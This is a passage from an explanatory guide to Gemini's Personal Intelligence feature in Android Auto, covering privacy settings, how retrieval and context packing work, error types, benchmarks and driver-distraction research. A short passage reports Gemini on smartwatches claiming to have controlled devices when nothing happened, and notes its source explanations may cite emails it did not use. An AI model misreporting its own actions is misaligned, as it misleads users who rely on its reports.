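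Drivers need the privacy policy for their make of car and the contract for its connected services to find out for certain whether the manufacturer stores navigation destinations or cabin microphone recordings, and how an owner can delete them. Turning off a connected app in Gemini limits what Gemini can read, but doesn't affect data the car collects itself, such as its location history.

### Three ways to set it up

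**Connecting everything** suits someone who usually drives alone, keeps bookings and plans in Google's apps, and has little in a personal account that would cause trouble if a reviewer saw an excerpt. Only this arrangement allows all of Google's examples, including the car wash in last week's photo. It is a poor choice for a therapist, lawyer or journalist whose personal inbox contains other people's secrets.

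A driver who connects every app can still reduce their exposure. Changing automatic deletion from 18 months to 3 has little downside, since few people need to return to older conversations. The driver can also leave off the setting that lets Google use voice recordings, and can probably disconnect YouTube without losing anything useful while driving.

Many drivers would probably connect only Calendar and Maps if they could, but the settings don't allow it. Calendar shares a switch with Gmail and Drive, and saved places in Maps share one with the search history. Turning on both switches gives Gemini access to most of the data a cautious driver would want to withhold.

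For most people who want the feature at all, connecting only Workspace is a reasonable place to start. Gemini can then find an appointment and use public information from Maps to help the driver get there, without access to photos, searches or viewing history. The driver has to accept that Gemini can also access Gmail, but this lets it find flight and hotel bookings, which are among the most useful requests in a car. Drivers can add Photos later if they miss it.

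Someone who doesn't want Gemini to have access to their existing email could set up a second personal Google Account with an almost empty inbox and use it only for appointments. They would have to maintain two calendars and switch accounts in the app, so few people are likely to keep it up.

A driver who wants no apps connected has to turn off every app on the list, including any older connections, and turn off Memory separately. Some apps work with Gemini automatically until the user disconnects them, so the driver needs to check the whole list. Typing "@" and an app's name into Gemini on the web can also connect that app, sometimes with no request for confirmation.

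This leaves ordinary navigation, calls, messages and music. Drivers can also personalize Gemini a little with written instructions, which they can edit or delete. Snyder had already given Gemini his girlfriend's name and phone number, and saw little reason to connect his apps as well. A vegetarian could state that preference and get suitable restaurant suggestions without letting Gemini infer it from years of email. Drivers choose which facts Gemini has and can read them all in one place.

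Disconnecting the apps doesn't stop Google from saving the remaining chats or training on them. To stop that, the driver has to turn off Keep Activity. Calls and messages still work on Android with the setting off, but Google says Gemini can't use public information from Maps, Flights and Hotels, so it may not be able to say which pharmacy on the route is still open. Drivers can try a few of their usual requests while parked and decide whether they can manage without the ones that stop working. If they later turn Keep Activity back on, Gemini regains access to the apps that were connected before, so drivers who don't want this need to disconnect the apps first.

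## How Gemini answers a driver's question from personal data

Once drivers have connected Workspace, they can ask questions such as "What's my flight gate? And is my flight on time?" without giving an airline, flight number or date. They hear one short answer. 石井 (2026) writes in *Android Auto、Gemini「パーソナル インテリジェンス」展開*, a Japanese report on the release, that Gemini searches and makes inferences in the background.

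Google's fullest account of how Gemini finds and uses personal data is *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper about the Gemini app that Google published nine months before the release for cars. Google seems to have published no equivalent for Android Auto, so some of the steps described here for cars are inferences.

### From the question to the spoken answer

| Step | What Google documents | What is inference |
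|---|---|---|
| Understanding the speech | Google turns the driver's speech into text | How Gemini separates the two questions |
| Finding the booking | Gemini can search recent emails for a trip | How it chooses among several flights |
| Looking up the flight | The answer includes the current flight status | Which service supplies the live data |
| Combining the two | Gemini can use details from several sources in one answer | Which source it trusts if they disagree |
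| Speaking the result | Gemini answers aloud | How it decides what to leave out |

An image in Kim's post shows the driver's words as text on the car's screen, next to the map. A passenger can read the text to check whether Gemini misheard a name.

Gemini then has to determine whether the question calls for personal data. According to Venkatachary, it distinguishes general questions from personal ones and answers the general ones faster. The word "my" makes the flight question easy to classify. "Find somewhere for lunch" is harder, because the driver may want the nearest place or one that suits their tastes. Venkatachary also writes that Google is moving toward using personal information as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction", so Gemini may start to treat more borderline questions as personal.

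When a driver asks about "my flight," Gemini may have to choose among several bookings. A frequent traveler's inbox may contain last month's trip, the return leg of the current one and a ticket bought for a relative. Gemini probably picks the next departure based on the date and time, though Google hasn't said how it chooses.

Gemini has to find the booking before it can check whether the plane is late, because it needs to know which flight to look up. It probably needs live data for the gate as well. Airlines often assign gates close to departure and can change them afterwards, so a confirmation email may have no gate or an old one. The email would then mainly supply the flight number and date. Google hasn't named the source of the live data in the car, but Google Flights is a likely candidate because Gemini already uses its public information.

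Emails and live data can conflict. If a morning email gives gate B12 and the live data gives B40, Gemini should direct the driver to B40, but Google hasn't confirmed that it always uses the live data.

The spoken answer might be "Your flight to Denver leaves from gate B40 and is 20 minutes late." Including the destination helps because a driver who is going to Chicago will notice that Gemini picked the wrong booking. An answer with only the gate and the delay could sound correct even if it came from the wrong booking.

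Answers that use personal data take longer than general ones. On a phone, the user may see the word "Personalizing" while Gemini works, and with some models can tap "Answer now" to shorten the wait. Google has not published response times for personal questions in a car.

### Why Gemini doesn't read the whole mailbox

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than English words. Gemini 3, the model series in Venkatachary's paper, has a context window of one million tokens.

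That is too small for many people's email. Suppose a driver has 20,000 emails with an average of 300 tokens each:

20,000 × 300 = 6,000,000 tokens

The mailbox is six times the size of the context window. If Google's software selects 40 emails that may bear on the question, the model has far less to read:

40 × 300 = 12,000 tokens

This is 0.2% of the mailbox and 1.2% of the context window. The numbers are illustrative because Google hasn't published how many emails it selects for a typical question.

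Venkatachary writes that a person's emails and photos often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", much more than six times. Photos could account for much of the difference. If the same driver had 30,000 photos at 1,000 tokens each, they would add 30 million tokens, for a total of 36 million.

Gemini would still need to select emails if it had a larger context window. A model with room for two million tokens could read only a third of this mailbox. Even if the whole mailbox fit, the model would have to process 500 times as much text as in the 40 selected emails, and process it again for the next question unless Google had stored some of the earlier computation. Finding one flight number would take longer, and Google would have to pay for much more computing.

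Google calls its solution context packing. Venkatachary uses the term for both the problem and the technique. The problem is to let a model reason accurately, in real time, over large amounts of personal data from separate sources without compromising privacy. The technique is to "dynamically identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information" and put them into the model's working memory.

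### How the system finds the right items

The Gemini model interprets the driver's question and writes the answer. It gets the data it needs through the Personal Intelligence engine, which is software Google built for this feature. The engine retrieves data from several connected apps at once.

The model uses the engine through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program. For the flight question, it might request recent emails about upcoming flights. The engine searches the apps the user has connected and returns what it finds. The model can then make another request if the results are insufficient. Google encrypts the data in storage and in transit between its systems.

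A keyword search would often fail because a driver may ask about a "flight" when the airline's email has the subject line "Your trip to Denver" and never uses that word. Venkatachary writes that the engine's retrieval builds on Google's research into dense retrieval, which compares meanings rather than words, and gives Gemini Embeddings as an example.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model produces the list, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose the first number measures how much a text concerns travel and the second how much it concerns money:

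| Text | Travel | Money | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's question | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Airline confirmation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| Bank statement | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists of numbers point. If *q* is the question's list and *e* is the email's, the formula is:

similarity = (*q* · *e*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*e*|)

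The top part multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which for the airline confirmation gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, about 0.91 and 0.85. Dividing by this product keeps a text from scoring higher just because its numbers are larger. The result is about 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction. The bank statement scores much lower, so the search would rank it below the airline's email.

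When a driver asks about a flight, this method would give last year's confirmation from the same airline nearly the same score as this week's, because the two emails have almost the same meaning. The system also needs the date to tell them apart, whether the engine filters the emails by date or the model compares them after reading them. The method can also have trouble with exact strings, such as a booking code. Keyword search handles those better, so many search systems combine the two methods. Google may do so here, but Venkatachary doesn't give the engine's ranking method or the number of items it returns.

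### What reaches the model

SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Personal Intelligence personalization tool for Gemini* (2026) describes context packing as a way for Gemini to find and use only the user data relevant to a request, which matches the example of the 40 emails. But Google also uses the word "synthesize" in its own description, which suggests that the system condenses some of what it finds instead of always passing on whole emails.

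Google's statements about training support this reading because they mention summaries, excerpts and inferences that help Gemini answer. If the system reduced each of the 40 emails to a 50-token excerpt, the model would receive 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000. That would leave more room for photos, calendar entries and the conversation.

This saving risks leaving out information the model needs. A summary that keeps the flight number but drops the sentence "this booking replaces your earlier one" could lead the model to the wrong flight, as could an email that the engine never selects. A more capable model may detect that something is missing and search again, but it can't use a message it hasn't received.

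Using only some of the data for an answer doesn't narrow the permission the driver gave. Gemini may read only a few emails, but the engine that finds them needs access to all of the driver's mail.

### Whether this is still how it works in cars

The paper is from January 2026, and Google has released newer models since. As of early December, the company appears not to have published a revised description of context packing or said which model answers personal questions in Android Auto. The one-million-token window is for Gemini 3, so it may not apply to the model in use now.

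Google can probably change the model without replacing the rest of the system. Venkatachary presents the model and the engine as separate components, and Woodward wrote at the January launch that Personal Intelligence worked with every model users could choose in the Gemini app. A driver could get a better or worse answer to the same question after Google switches models, even with the same inbox and settings.

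Google probably still retrieves only a small amount of data for each request, because people's mailboxes and photo libraries keep growing and drivers need quick answers. The engine may well have changed since the paper, as Google listed better retrieval and better use of long contexts among its research aims.

### What Google's other examples require

"Take me to my doctor's appointment" probably needs the least searching, because a calendar has far fewer entries than an inbox and Gemini can ignore past ones. Recognizing the right entry is harder, since the driver may have written "Dr. Patel 3pm", "checkup" or only the name of a clinic, and may also have a dentist's appointment that day. Gemini then passes the address to Maps. If the entry has no address, Gemini would have to find one in an email from the clinic or in public information on Maps. Drivers can make this request more reliable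 by adding the location when they create the appointment.

To find the car wash in last week's photo, Gemini can limit its search to pictures from that week, look for one that shows a car wash, and identify the business from the photo's location or a sign in the picture. Google hasn't published the order of these steps. The location could lead to the wrong business, because Google Photos only estimates where some pictures were taken, and the photo may have been taken from across the street.

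Gemini gives the driver a name and a route, so it doesn't have to show the picture. That may have made the feature easier to release. Venkatachary said in January that showing a specific photo carried its own risk of inaccuracy, and that Google was still testing such answers before releasing them more widely.

When a driver asks for the coffee shop from yesterday's conversation, Gemini relies on past chats, so the request can work with Gmail and Photos disconnected. Gemini has to find the right conversation and then the right café in it. This is simple if the driver discussed one independent café, but harder if they compared three or named a chain with several branches in town. After identifying the café, Gemini still needs Maps for the address, because people rarely mention one in conversation.

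*Android Auto Just Got A Big New Update Drivers Should Know About* (Bizzaco, 2026) gives two more example requests, one for a movie's starting time and one for the traffic on the way there. Gemini can answer both even if the driver doesn't name the theater. If there is a ticket in Gmail, Gemini could get the theater and time from the email. Without a ticket, it may have to assume that the driver is going to their usual theater, and it still has to work out which movie they mean, so its answer is much less certain.

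The request for an indoor restaurant with the driver's usual kind of atmosphere needs the most inference. Maps can supply the route and public information about the restaurants, but the driver is unlikely to have described their taste in an email, so Gemini has to infer it from several pieces of evidence.

Venkatachary describes a similar request made on a phone, for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip and looks for earlier restaurant reservations that indicate what the user enjoys. It can also consider the flight's arrival time and places the user has saved but not yet visited. The final list may also draw on photos, past chats, searches and YouTube history. Gemini reads the hotel's address from a booking but infers the user's taste in food from the other data.

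### Looking up a fact and inferring a preference

Venkatachary and Woodward both write that Personal Intelligence often combines retrieval with reasoning in one answer. A driver can check a retrieved detail, such as a flight number, by later opening the email that contains it. A preference for quiet restaurants is harder to check because Gemini may infer it from a dozen reservations, and it may not be written in any of them.

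Gemini can also draw a wrong inference from accurate data. Suppose nine of a driver's last twelve restaurant reservations were at steakhouses. The driver may love steak, or may have a client who does, and better retrieval of the reservation emails wouldn't show which is true. Google's paper lists mistaking someone else's preferences for the user's as a known error.

Drivers can state some preferences themselves, so that Gemini can look them up instead of inferring them. This works well for diets and allergies, which are easy to put into words, but is harder for taste in atmosphere.

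Woodward's visit to the tire shop involved both operations. He used Gemini on a phone rather than in a car's own system, and the story is a Google executive's account of a success, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

| What Gemini provided | Where it came from | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Tire specifications for a 2019 Honda minivan | Public information | Lookup |
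| The suggestion of all-weather tires | Family road trips in Google Photos | Inference |
| Ratings and prices | Probably the web | Lookup |
| The license plate number | A picture in Google Photos | Lookup |
| The van's trim, or exact version | Gmail | Lookup |

Woodward noted that any chatbot could find the specifications. Gemini went further by suggesting one option for daily driving and another for all weather.

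Finding the plate number was a lookup, even though Gemini had to read it from an image. Only one number is correct, and Woodward could have checked it by walking back to the parking lot. To suggest all-weather tires, Gemini had to assume that the pictures were evidence of road trips, that the family would make similar trips again, and that the conditions on those trips called for different tires. Each assumption is reasonable, but the photos don't prove any of them, and the family might have been about to sell the van.

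The right tires may also depend on the car's trim, because different versions of the same model can use different tire sizes. In Woodward's account, Gemini suggests tires before it finds the trim in Gmail, and he doesn't explain how it chose the size. Anyone who repeats his experiment should compare Gemini's answer with the size printed on their current tires before buying.

Woodward's other example relies more on inference. Gemini used the family's interests and past trips to suggest an overnight train journey for spring break and board games to play on the way. The family can ignore a poor suggestion, but a driver may already have left the highway to follow one.

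### What Gemini can do after it answers

After Gemini finds the address of an appointment, it also has to start the route. Google explained on its Android Developers Blog (2025) that navigation apps can accept three kinds of instruction from Gemini, which Android calls "intents": start navigation, show search results, or carry out an action specific to the app, such as reporting a traffic jam. One of Google's examples was navigation to a place taken from an email.

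Gemini finds the destination and passes it to a navigation app, so it doesn't need to plan the route itself. If the driver uses another company's app, that company may receive the address of a clinic, for example, but it doesn't need the calendar entry that contained the address.

Gemini can also use the information it finds to make calls, send messages, and write notes and to-do lists. A driver who learns that a flight is late could then ask Gemini to tell the person waiting at the destination. Kim's suggestions show that drivers can continue a conversation this way and change the subject without starting again.

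Google appears not to have published a list of the actions that Gemini confirms before carrying them out in a car. The available examples point in different directions:

- In Leong's account of the doctor's appointment, Gemini goes from the address to the route and then to navigation, with no question in between.
- When a driver in Google's example for cars with Google built-in remarks that it is foggy and freezing, Gemini announces that it is turning up the heat and switching on the defroster. It doesn't ask first.
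- Magic Cue prepares a reply to a message, but the driver has to tap the screen to send it.
- Gadget Hacks reports that another Android Auto feature also requires a physical tap, so the driver can't confirm the action by voice alone.

Gemini may act at once when a driver can easily reverse the result, and wait when the action affects someone else. A driver can cancel a route or turn the heat down, but can't take back a message that a client has read. Four examples are too few to establish this as a rule, so a driver may not always get a chance to stop a mistake.

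Drivers can split the request in two to confirm the address themselves before the car starts giving directions. Instead of saying "Take me to my doctor's appointment", they can ask "Where and when is my next doctor's appointment?", listen to the answer and then say "Take me there." This takes a few seconds longer.

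## Checking answers and correcting mistakes

Drivers can catch some of Gemini's mistakes, such as choosing the dentist instead of the doctor, by asking for the address before starting a route. The address won't show that the clinic has canceled the appointment, or that Gemini suggested a restaurant based on a mistaken idea of what the driver likes. Catching those mistakes takes other checks, and some checks work only while the car is parked.

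### Five kinds of mistake

| Mistake | How it could appear in the car | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Directions to the dentist when the driver meant the doctor | A missed appointment |
| Outdated item | Directions to a hotel where the driver canceled the booking | A wasted trip |
| Wrong inference | A suggested stop at a golf shop for someone who dislikes golf | A detour, or worse if the inference concerns an allergy |
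| Over-personalization | Only coffee shops when the driver asks for somewhere to rest | A better stop that the driver never hears about |
| Right item, wrong live information | The right flight with an old gate | A missed flight |

In the January paper on the Gemini app, Venkatachary lists known problems with personal data and gives examples. None of the examples is set in a car, so any conclusion about drivers is an inference.

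Gemini may give a wrong answer because it never retrieved the right item. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, but Gemini has information on only a fraction of them. A driver who asks "Do I have any other stops today?" could hear about only two of three appointments, with no hint that one is missing.

Bookings are especially likely to be out of date. According to Google's paper, the model often treats a record of a transaction as proof that the user went through with it, and misses a later return or cancellation. It might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. A hotel confirmation also stays in the inbox after the guest cancels, so Gemini could direct a driver to a hotel where they no longer have a booking. Google also reports that the model confuses dates, for example by describing an application deadline as past when it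 is still to come.

The best-known wrong inference is Woodward's example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini may conclude that the parent loves golf, when they are there for their son. Receipts can mislead it too. Someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday may start getting suggestions for nearby concerts. Gemini can also mistake a mother for a grandmother or label a sibling as a friend, which matters if the driver says "Take me to Mom's".

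Some of these errors would upset a driver more than a detour would. Google warns that Gemini may lack information about a divorce or a death in the family, and could suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. In a car, it would say this aloud, and the driver's children might hear.

Over-personalization is the use of personal information where it doesn't belong, even if the information is accurate. Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for cases where the model relies too heavily on one thing it has inferred about the user. For example, someone who likes coffee shops might ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary focused on coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up might ask what socks to buy and get only running socks as suggestions. In the first case, telling Gemini "I don't like coffee" would be the wrong correction, because the person does like coffee.

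Google's list doesn't mention wrong public information, such as an old gate number or a shop that has closed, but reviewers have encountered it.

### What reviewers found

In *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, a review for The Verge, Johnson (2026) described asking Gemini for less familiar neighborhoods to visit for an afternoon of photography and coffee. Gemini inferred from personal data that Johnson had once lived in Ballard and left Ballard off the list. But it placed a restaurant in the wrong neighborhood, invented a branch of a café in an old brewery building, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps showed as closed.

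Johnson also asked for bicycle routes with a coffee stop. Gemini supplied links to routes it had supposedly created in Google Maps, but the links opened different directions. Drivers are less likely to have this problem, because the navigation app plans the route once Gemini has passed it a destination. But they could still easily be sent to the closed shop. A correct personal detail may make that mistake harder to suspect, since an answer that mentions where someone used to live sounds well informed.

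A test from April was closer to the requests Google advertises for cars. In Tremendous' *I tested Google's new Personal Intelligence* (2026), an angel investor asked Gemini for the flight number of his upcoming trip to Tokyo. Gemini answered that he was flying Japan Airlines to Narita, but he had booked United to Haneda. The post doesn't explain the error. Gemini may have found the wrong email or guessed a common airline and airport for Tokyo without finding any booking.

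The same blogger had better results with two other requests. Gemini found a photo from a family visit to Kentucky. It also listed the company founders he had emailed most a year earlier in about 30 seconds, a task he thought would have taken him at least half an hour. The flight question looks like the easiest of the three, so drivers can't assume that Gemini will answer simple requests correctly.

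In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell complained that Gemini over-personalized its answers. When she asked for a chicken recipe, it brought up a book fair she would be attending in September. She noticed the pattern when she compared the answers with those from her work account, which doesn't have Personal Intelligence. It happened "nearly every time", she wrote, and the answers became more focused once she turned the feature off. In a car, the driver has to listen to irrelevant details that a reader could skip on a screen.

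These are three people's experiences on phones and computers, and none of the three counted successes and failures. This is enough to show that the errors occur in ordinary use, but not how often. Google has also released newer models since the January and April tests.

No test of Personal Intelligence in a car appears to have come out between 20 October and early December, though reports such as Bonifacic's covered the launch. The nearest evidence is from September, when drivers were moving to Gemini without the new feature. Hawkins (2026), in *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated*, wrote that Gemini's skill with complicated questions doesn't always carry over to the short requests people make while driving. After 598 votes in a reader poll in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026), 29% had chosen "Too chatty and unreliable"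 and 17% had chosen one of the two favorable answers. The poll is weak evidence about accuracy because annoyed drivers are more likely to vote and the "Too chatty and unreliable" option combines two complaints.

### Tests on real emails and photos

Researchers have used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well other systems answer questions from personal records. The results show which kinds of question are hard, but they don't measure Gemini's accuracy in a car.

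*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATM-Bench, which is built from about four years of real personal data: 6,741 emails, 3,759 images and 533 videos. People wrote more than 1,000 questions and marked the items needed to answer each one. One question asks for the total cost of hotels, and the system has to use the amount on a final invoice, which replaces the one in the booking email. Ordinary questions need 1.6 items on average, while those in a separate hard set need 6.3.

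The researchers also gave some models exactly the right items, so any remaining errors came from reading and reasoning rather than search. In October, *MemSteer* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reported better results on the same benchmark with software that automatically adjusts how a system stores and searches a person's records.

| System | Main score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that Mei and colleagues compared in March | 41.5 to 51.0 | 10.0 to 17.6 |
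| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Huang and colleagues' search | 68.3 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash given the right items | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 given the right items | 85.3 | 74.7 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for incomplete lists. On the main questions, better search brought DeepSeek's model within 3.5 points of its score with perfect search. On the hard questions it was still 17 points short, but there are only 31 of them, so each is worth about three points.

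A request for one address resembles the main questions. A question about a trip with a rebooked flight, a changed hotel and a new meeting time is closer to the hard ones, on which even GPT-5 lost a quarter of the points despite being given all the right items. Drivers should check answers more carefully when their plans have changed several times.

Gemini may answer questions about photos less accurately when it has no written account of what they show. For *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected photos and videos from seven people, who added notes on what was happening and how they felt. The researchers turned these records into written conversations and asked 1,629 questions about them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.6% on recalling facts when it had the complete written history, but 57.4% when it had the pictures with their times and places and no conversations. Most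 people's photo libraries have no such notes, so a driver who asks about "the place we went for Dad's birthday" may be relying on Gemini to find the occasion in an email.

The model did worse at ranking options in the order a person would prefer, scoring 59.2 out of 100. This score measures how closely two rankings agree, not the percentage of correct answers. If the researchers scaled it in the usual way, a random order would score about 50. The test used one Gemini model in a research setup without Google's Personal Intelligence engine, so the scores don't carry over to Android Auto.

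Newer models also have trouble inferring preferences. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 42 people's daily lives for 28 to 44 days and had 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, predict their answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. The best result from the daily records alone was 55.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. It rose to 73.2% when the researchers added a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. About half the events in the records were synthetic, so the exact figures are less certain. Still, the low scores are a good reason for drivers to state important preferences themselves.

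*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for over-personalization, compared models with and without access to memories of a user on 1,700 test cases. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The memory systems often retrieved items for unrelated questions, and the models then gave those items more weight than the question. Filtering the memories afterwards helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse.

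That test used older models, and the pattern may be less uniform now. In August, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory system could increase over-personalization in some models and reduce it in others. If Google changes its model, the coffee-shop problem could therefore get better or worse.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose Gemini finds the right flight email 95% of the time, gets the right flight status 98% of the time, and reports both correctly 99% of the time. If the three steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole answer is right is:

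0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.922

The chance that ten such answers are all right is:

0.922¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

A driver who asked ten of these questions would therefore more likely than not get at least one wrong answer, even though each step works at least 95% of the time. The percentages are invented for illustration because Google has published none for these steps.

Most of the risk comes from the weakest step, finding the right email. If Gemini did that correctly 99% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row would rise to about 67%. Making the spoken report perfect instead would raise it only to about 49%.

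Errors probably aren't independent, because someone who shares an inbox with a partner and often rebooks flights will get more wrong answers than someone who takes one trip a year. If the average stayed at 92% but the errors were concentrated among certain drivers, those drivers would get several wrong answers, and more than 44% of all drivers would get ten right answers.

If the driver checks the answers and catches four out of five wrong ones, the rate of unnoticed errors falls from about 7.8% to 1.6%, and the chance of ten answers with no unnoticed error rises to about 85%. Most drivers would notice the wrong city, but a wrong gate is harder to catch because few know which gate to expect.

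### Checking an answer by voice

The checks below start with the quickest. They are best done before setting off, because every follow-up question also takes some of the driver's attention.

1. Ask for the source: "Which email is that from, and when did it arrive?"
2. Have Gemini read back the destination, with the business name, street and town, before starting the route.
3. Correct a false preference in one plain sentence, such as "I don't like golf."
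4. If personal details keep getting into the answer, try again without personalization while parked.
5. Stop when the next check would require reading. Park first, or ask a passenger to look.

The read-back works best when the driver also asks about travel time. A driver who has forgotten the clinic's street name but knows it is ten minutes away can tell something is wrong if Gemini announces a 45-minute drive. For a booking, it helps to ask "Is there a later email about this?" This prompts Gemini to look for a cancellation or change it may have missed.

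Drivers can't be sure that Gemini has done something just because it says so. Horne reports that Gemini on some smartwatches claimed to have controlled lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened. Google said it had fixed the fault. A driver who asks Gemini to send an urgent message could also call the recipient to check that it arrived.

Asking for the source is less useful for live information. A driver can recognize an email from the airline, but can't tell whether a gate number is current just by knowing which service supplied it. The airport's displays are a better check on arrival. For a shop or restaurant, the driver can ask Gemini to phone the business before making a long detour. A call would have revealed that the T-shirt shop was closed.

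### How far Gemini's sources help a driver

Google's Woodward wrote that Gemini "will try to reference or explain the information it used" from connected apps so that users can verify it. If Gemini doesn't do this, they can ask. This helps someone holding a phone, who can open the email and read it.

A driver shouldn't open the email, so they have to rely on Gemini's spoken explanation. If Gemini says "From an email that Northside Clinic sent on 3 November", the driver learns the sender and the date. A driver who knows that the clinic moved the appointment last week can then tell that Gemini has used an old message. But the driver can't tell from this explanation whether Gemini misread the time in the right email or left out a sentence about a new address.

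The explanation can also be wrong. Gemini produces it in much the same way as the answer, and could name an email it didn't use or give the wrong date. Google has published no figures on how often Gemini names its sources or does so correctly. Even when Gemini names the right email, the email itself may contain a mistake or a deliberate falsehood. Woodward's promise dates from January and concerned the app on the web and phones. Google hasn't explained how sources work in Android Auto.

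When Gemini has inferred a preference, the driver can ask "Why did you choose that one?" and listen for a false assumption. If Gemini answers "because you often book steakhouses," the driver can correct that assumption if it is wrong.

### Making a correction last

Google recommends correcting Gemini immediately, with sentences such as "Remember, I prefer window seats." Google also warns in its own paper that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. In the paper's example, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets another steakhouse suggestion a week later.

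This happens more often with ambiguous requests, according to Venkatachary, so "Don't suggest steakhouses" is probably safer than a remark about what the driver usually eats. Drivers can also add the preference to Gemini's written instructions once they have parked. People with a serious food allergy should ask the restaurant rather than rely on either method.

Correcting a preference doesn't fix a wrong record. If the calendar contains a clinic's old address, the driver needs to change the entry and say the new address aloud until Gemini's answers reflect the change. Deleting canceled bookings from the calendar removes one source of confusion, but the confirmation emails may remain.

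If Gemini over-personalizes an answer, the driver can clarify the request by saying, "Find the nearest place to park and rest. It doesn't need to have coffee." Once parked, the driver can also use the phone to regenerate the answer without personalization or start a temporary chat. Saying "Ignore my personal information" might have a similar effect, but Google doesn't describe it as equivalent.

If two voice attempts haven't settled the destination, a third is unlikely to be worth it. The driver can give Gemini an address they already know, or pull over somewhere safe and read the email.

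## Judging when to talk to Gemini while driving

The main safety argument for a voice assistant in a car is that drivers can ask Gemini about an email mostly without looking away from the road, as they would have to do to read it. According to C# Corner's *Gemini AI Rolls Out to Android Auto*, which covered the November 2025 launch, drivers can complete more complex tasks "while keeping their eyes on the road". That is largely true, but drivers can look at the road without paying full attention to it.

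Researchers divide distraction into three kinds, and speech helps with each to a different degree.

| Kind of distraction | Searching email on a phone | Asking Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Visual (eyes off the road) | Repeated looks at small text | Short looks at the car's screen |
| Manual (a hand off the wheel) | Holding the phone, typing, scrolling | A tap or button press, or nothing |
| Cognitive (attention off the driving) | Reading and remembering | Wording the question, listening, judging the answer |

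Speech removes nearly all manual distraction and much of the visual distraction. Cognitive distraction remains, and a conversation lasting several minutes can add to it.

### Where drivers look when they talk to Gemini

The most direct evidence comes from Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They tested a pre-release version of Gemini Live, the open-ended conversation mode, in Android Auto on public roads in Bowie, Maryland. They recruited 32 people, aged 18 to 60, to reach a target of 24. Participants drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for a little over an hour while wearing eye-tracking glasses.

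While driving, the participants asked Gemini single questions, had longer conversations with it and made hands-free phone calls. For comparison, they also drove while only following the on-screen map, with spoken directions off, and while doing a hard mental test in which they judged sums true or false and memorized words in between.

| Task | Typical length | Average look at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average look at the road |
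|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 5 minutes | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | About 1.5 minutes | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Longer Gemini conversation | Just over 2 minutes | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| One question to Gemini | 35 seconds | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |

Drivers' looks at the screen were short, averaging well under the two-second limit in US guidelines. But drivers who asked one question spent about 16% of the exchange looking at the screen (5.6 ÷ 35), compared with about 5% when they only followed the map. They also looked at the road for less than four seconds at a time. Monk and colleagues cite research in which six seconds was enough for drivers to rebuild their awareness of the traffic, and asking one question was the only task in which looks at the road were shorter than that.

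This matters for Personal Intelligence because "What's my flight gate?" is a single question. Drivers probably looked away from the road partly because the test required them to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live. A driver who starts with "Hey Google" or the steering-wheel button may look less. Averages can also hide an occasional long look, and one at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

### How much attention the conversation takes

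Monk and colleagues measured cognitive distraction with the detection response task. They attached a small device to each driver's collarbone that vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on one finger in response. Drivers with less attention to spare miss more vibrations and respond to the others more slowly.

| Task | Vibrations missed | Effect size compared with following the map |
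|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 28.7% | |
| Longer Gemini conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.63 |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.69 |
| Hard mental test | 52.3% | 1.04 |

The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Talking to Gemini therefore had a medium effect, about the same as a phone call, and drivers missed roughly 50% more vibrations than when they followed the map. The load stayed level through conversations of up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, but there was too little data on longer ones.

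Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe deployment of such assistants. The comparison with a phone call is reasonable, though the study does not rule out that Gemini is somewhat more demanding. The researchers note that the detection task separates easy tasks from very hard ones well but ranks those in the middle poorly. The difference between a single Gemini question and the hard mental test was not statistically significant. Of the 11 participants who disagreed that Gemini took the same effort as a call, six found Gemini harder.

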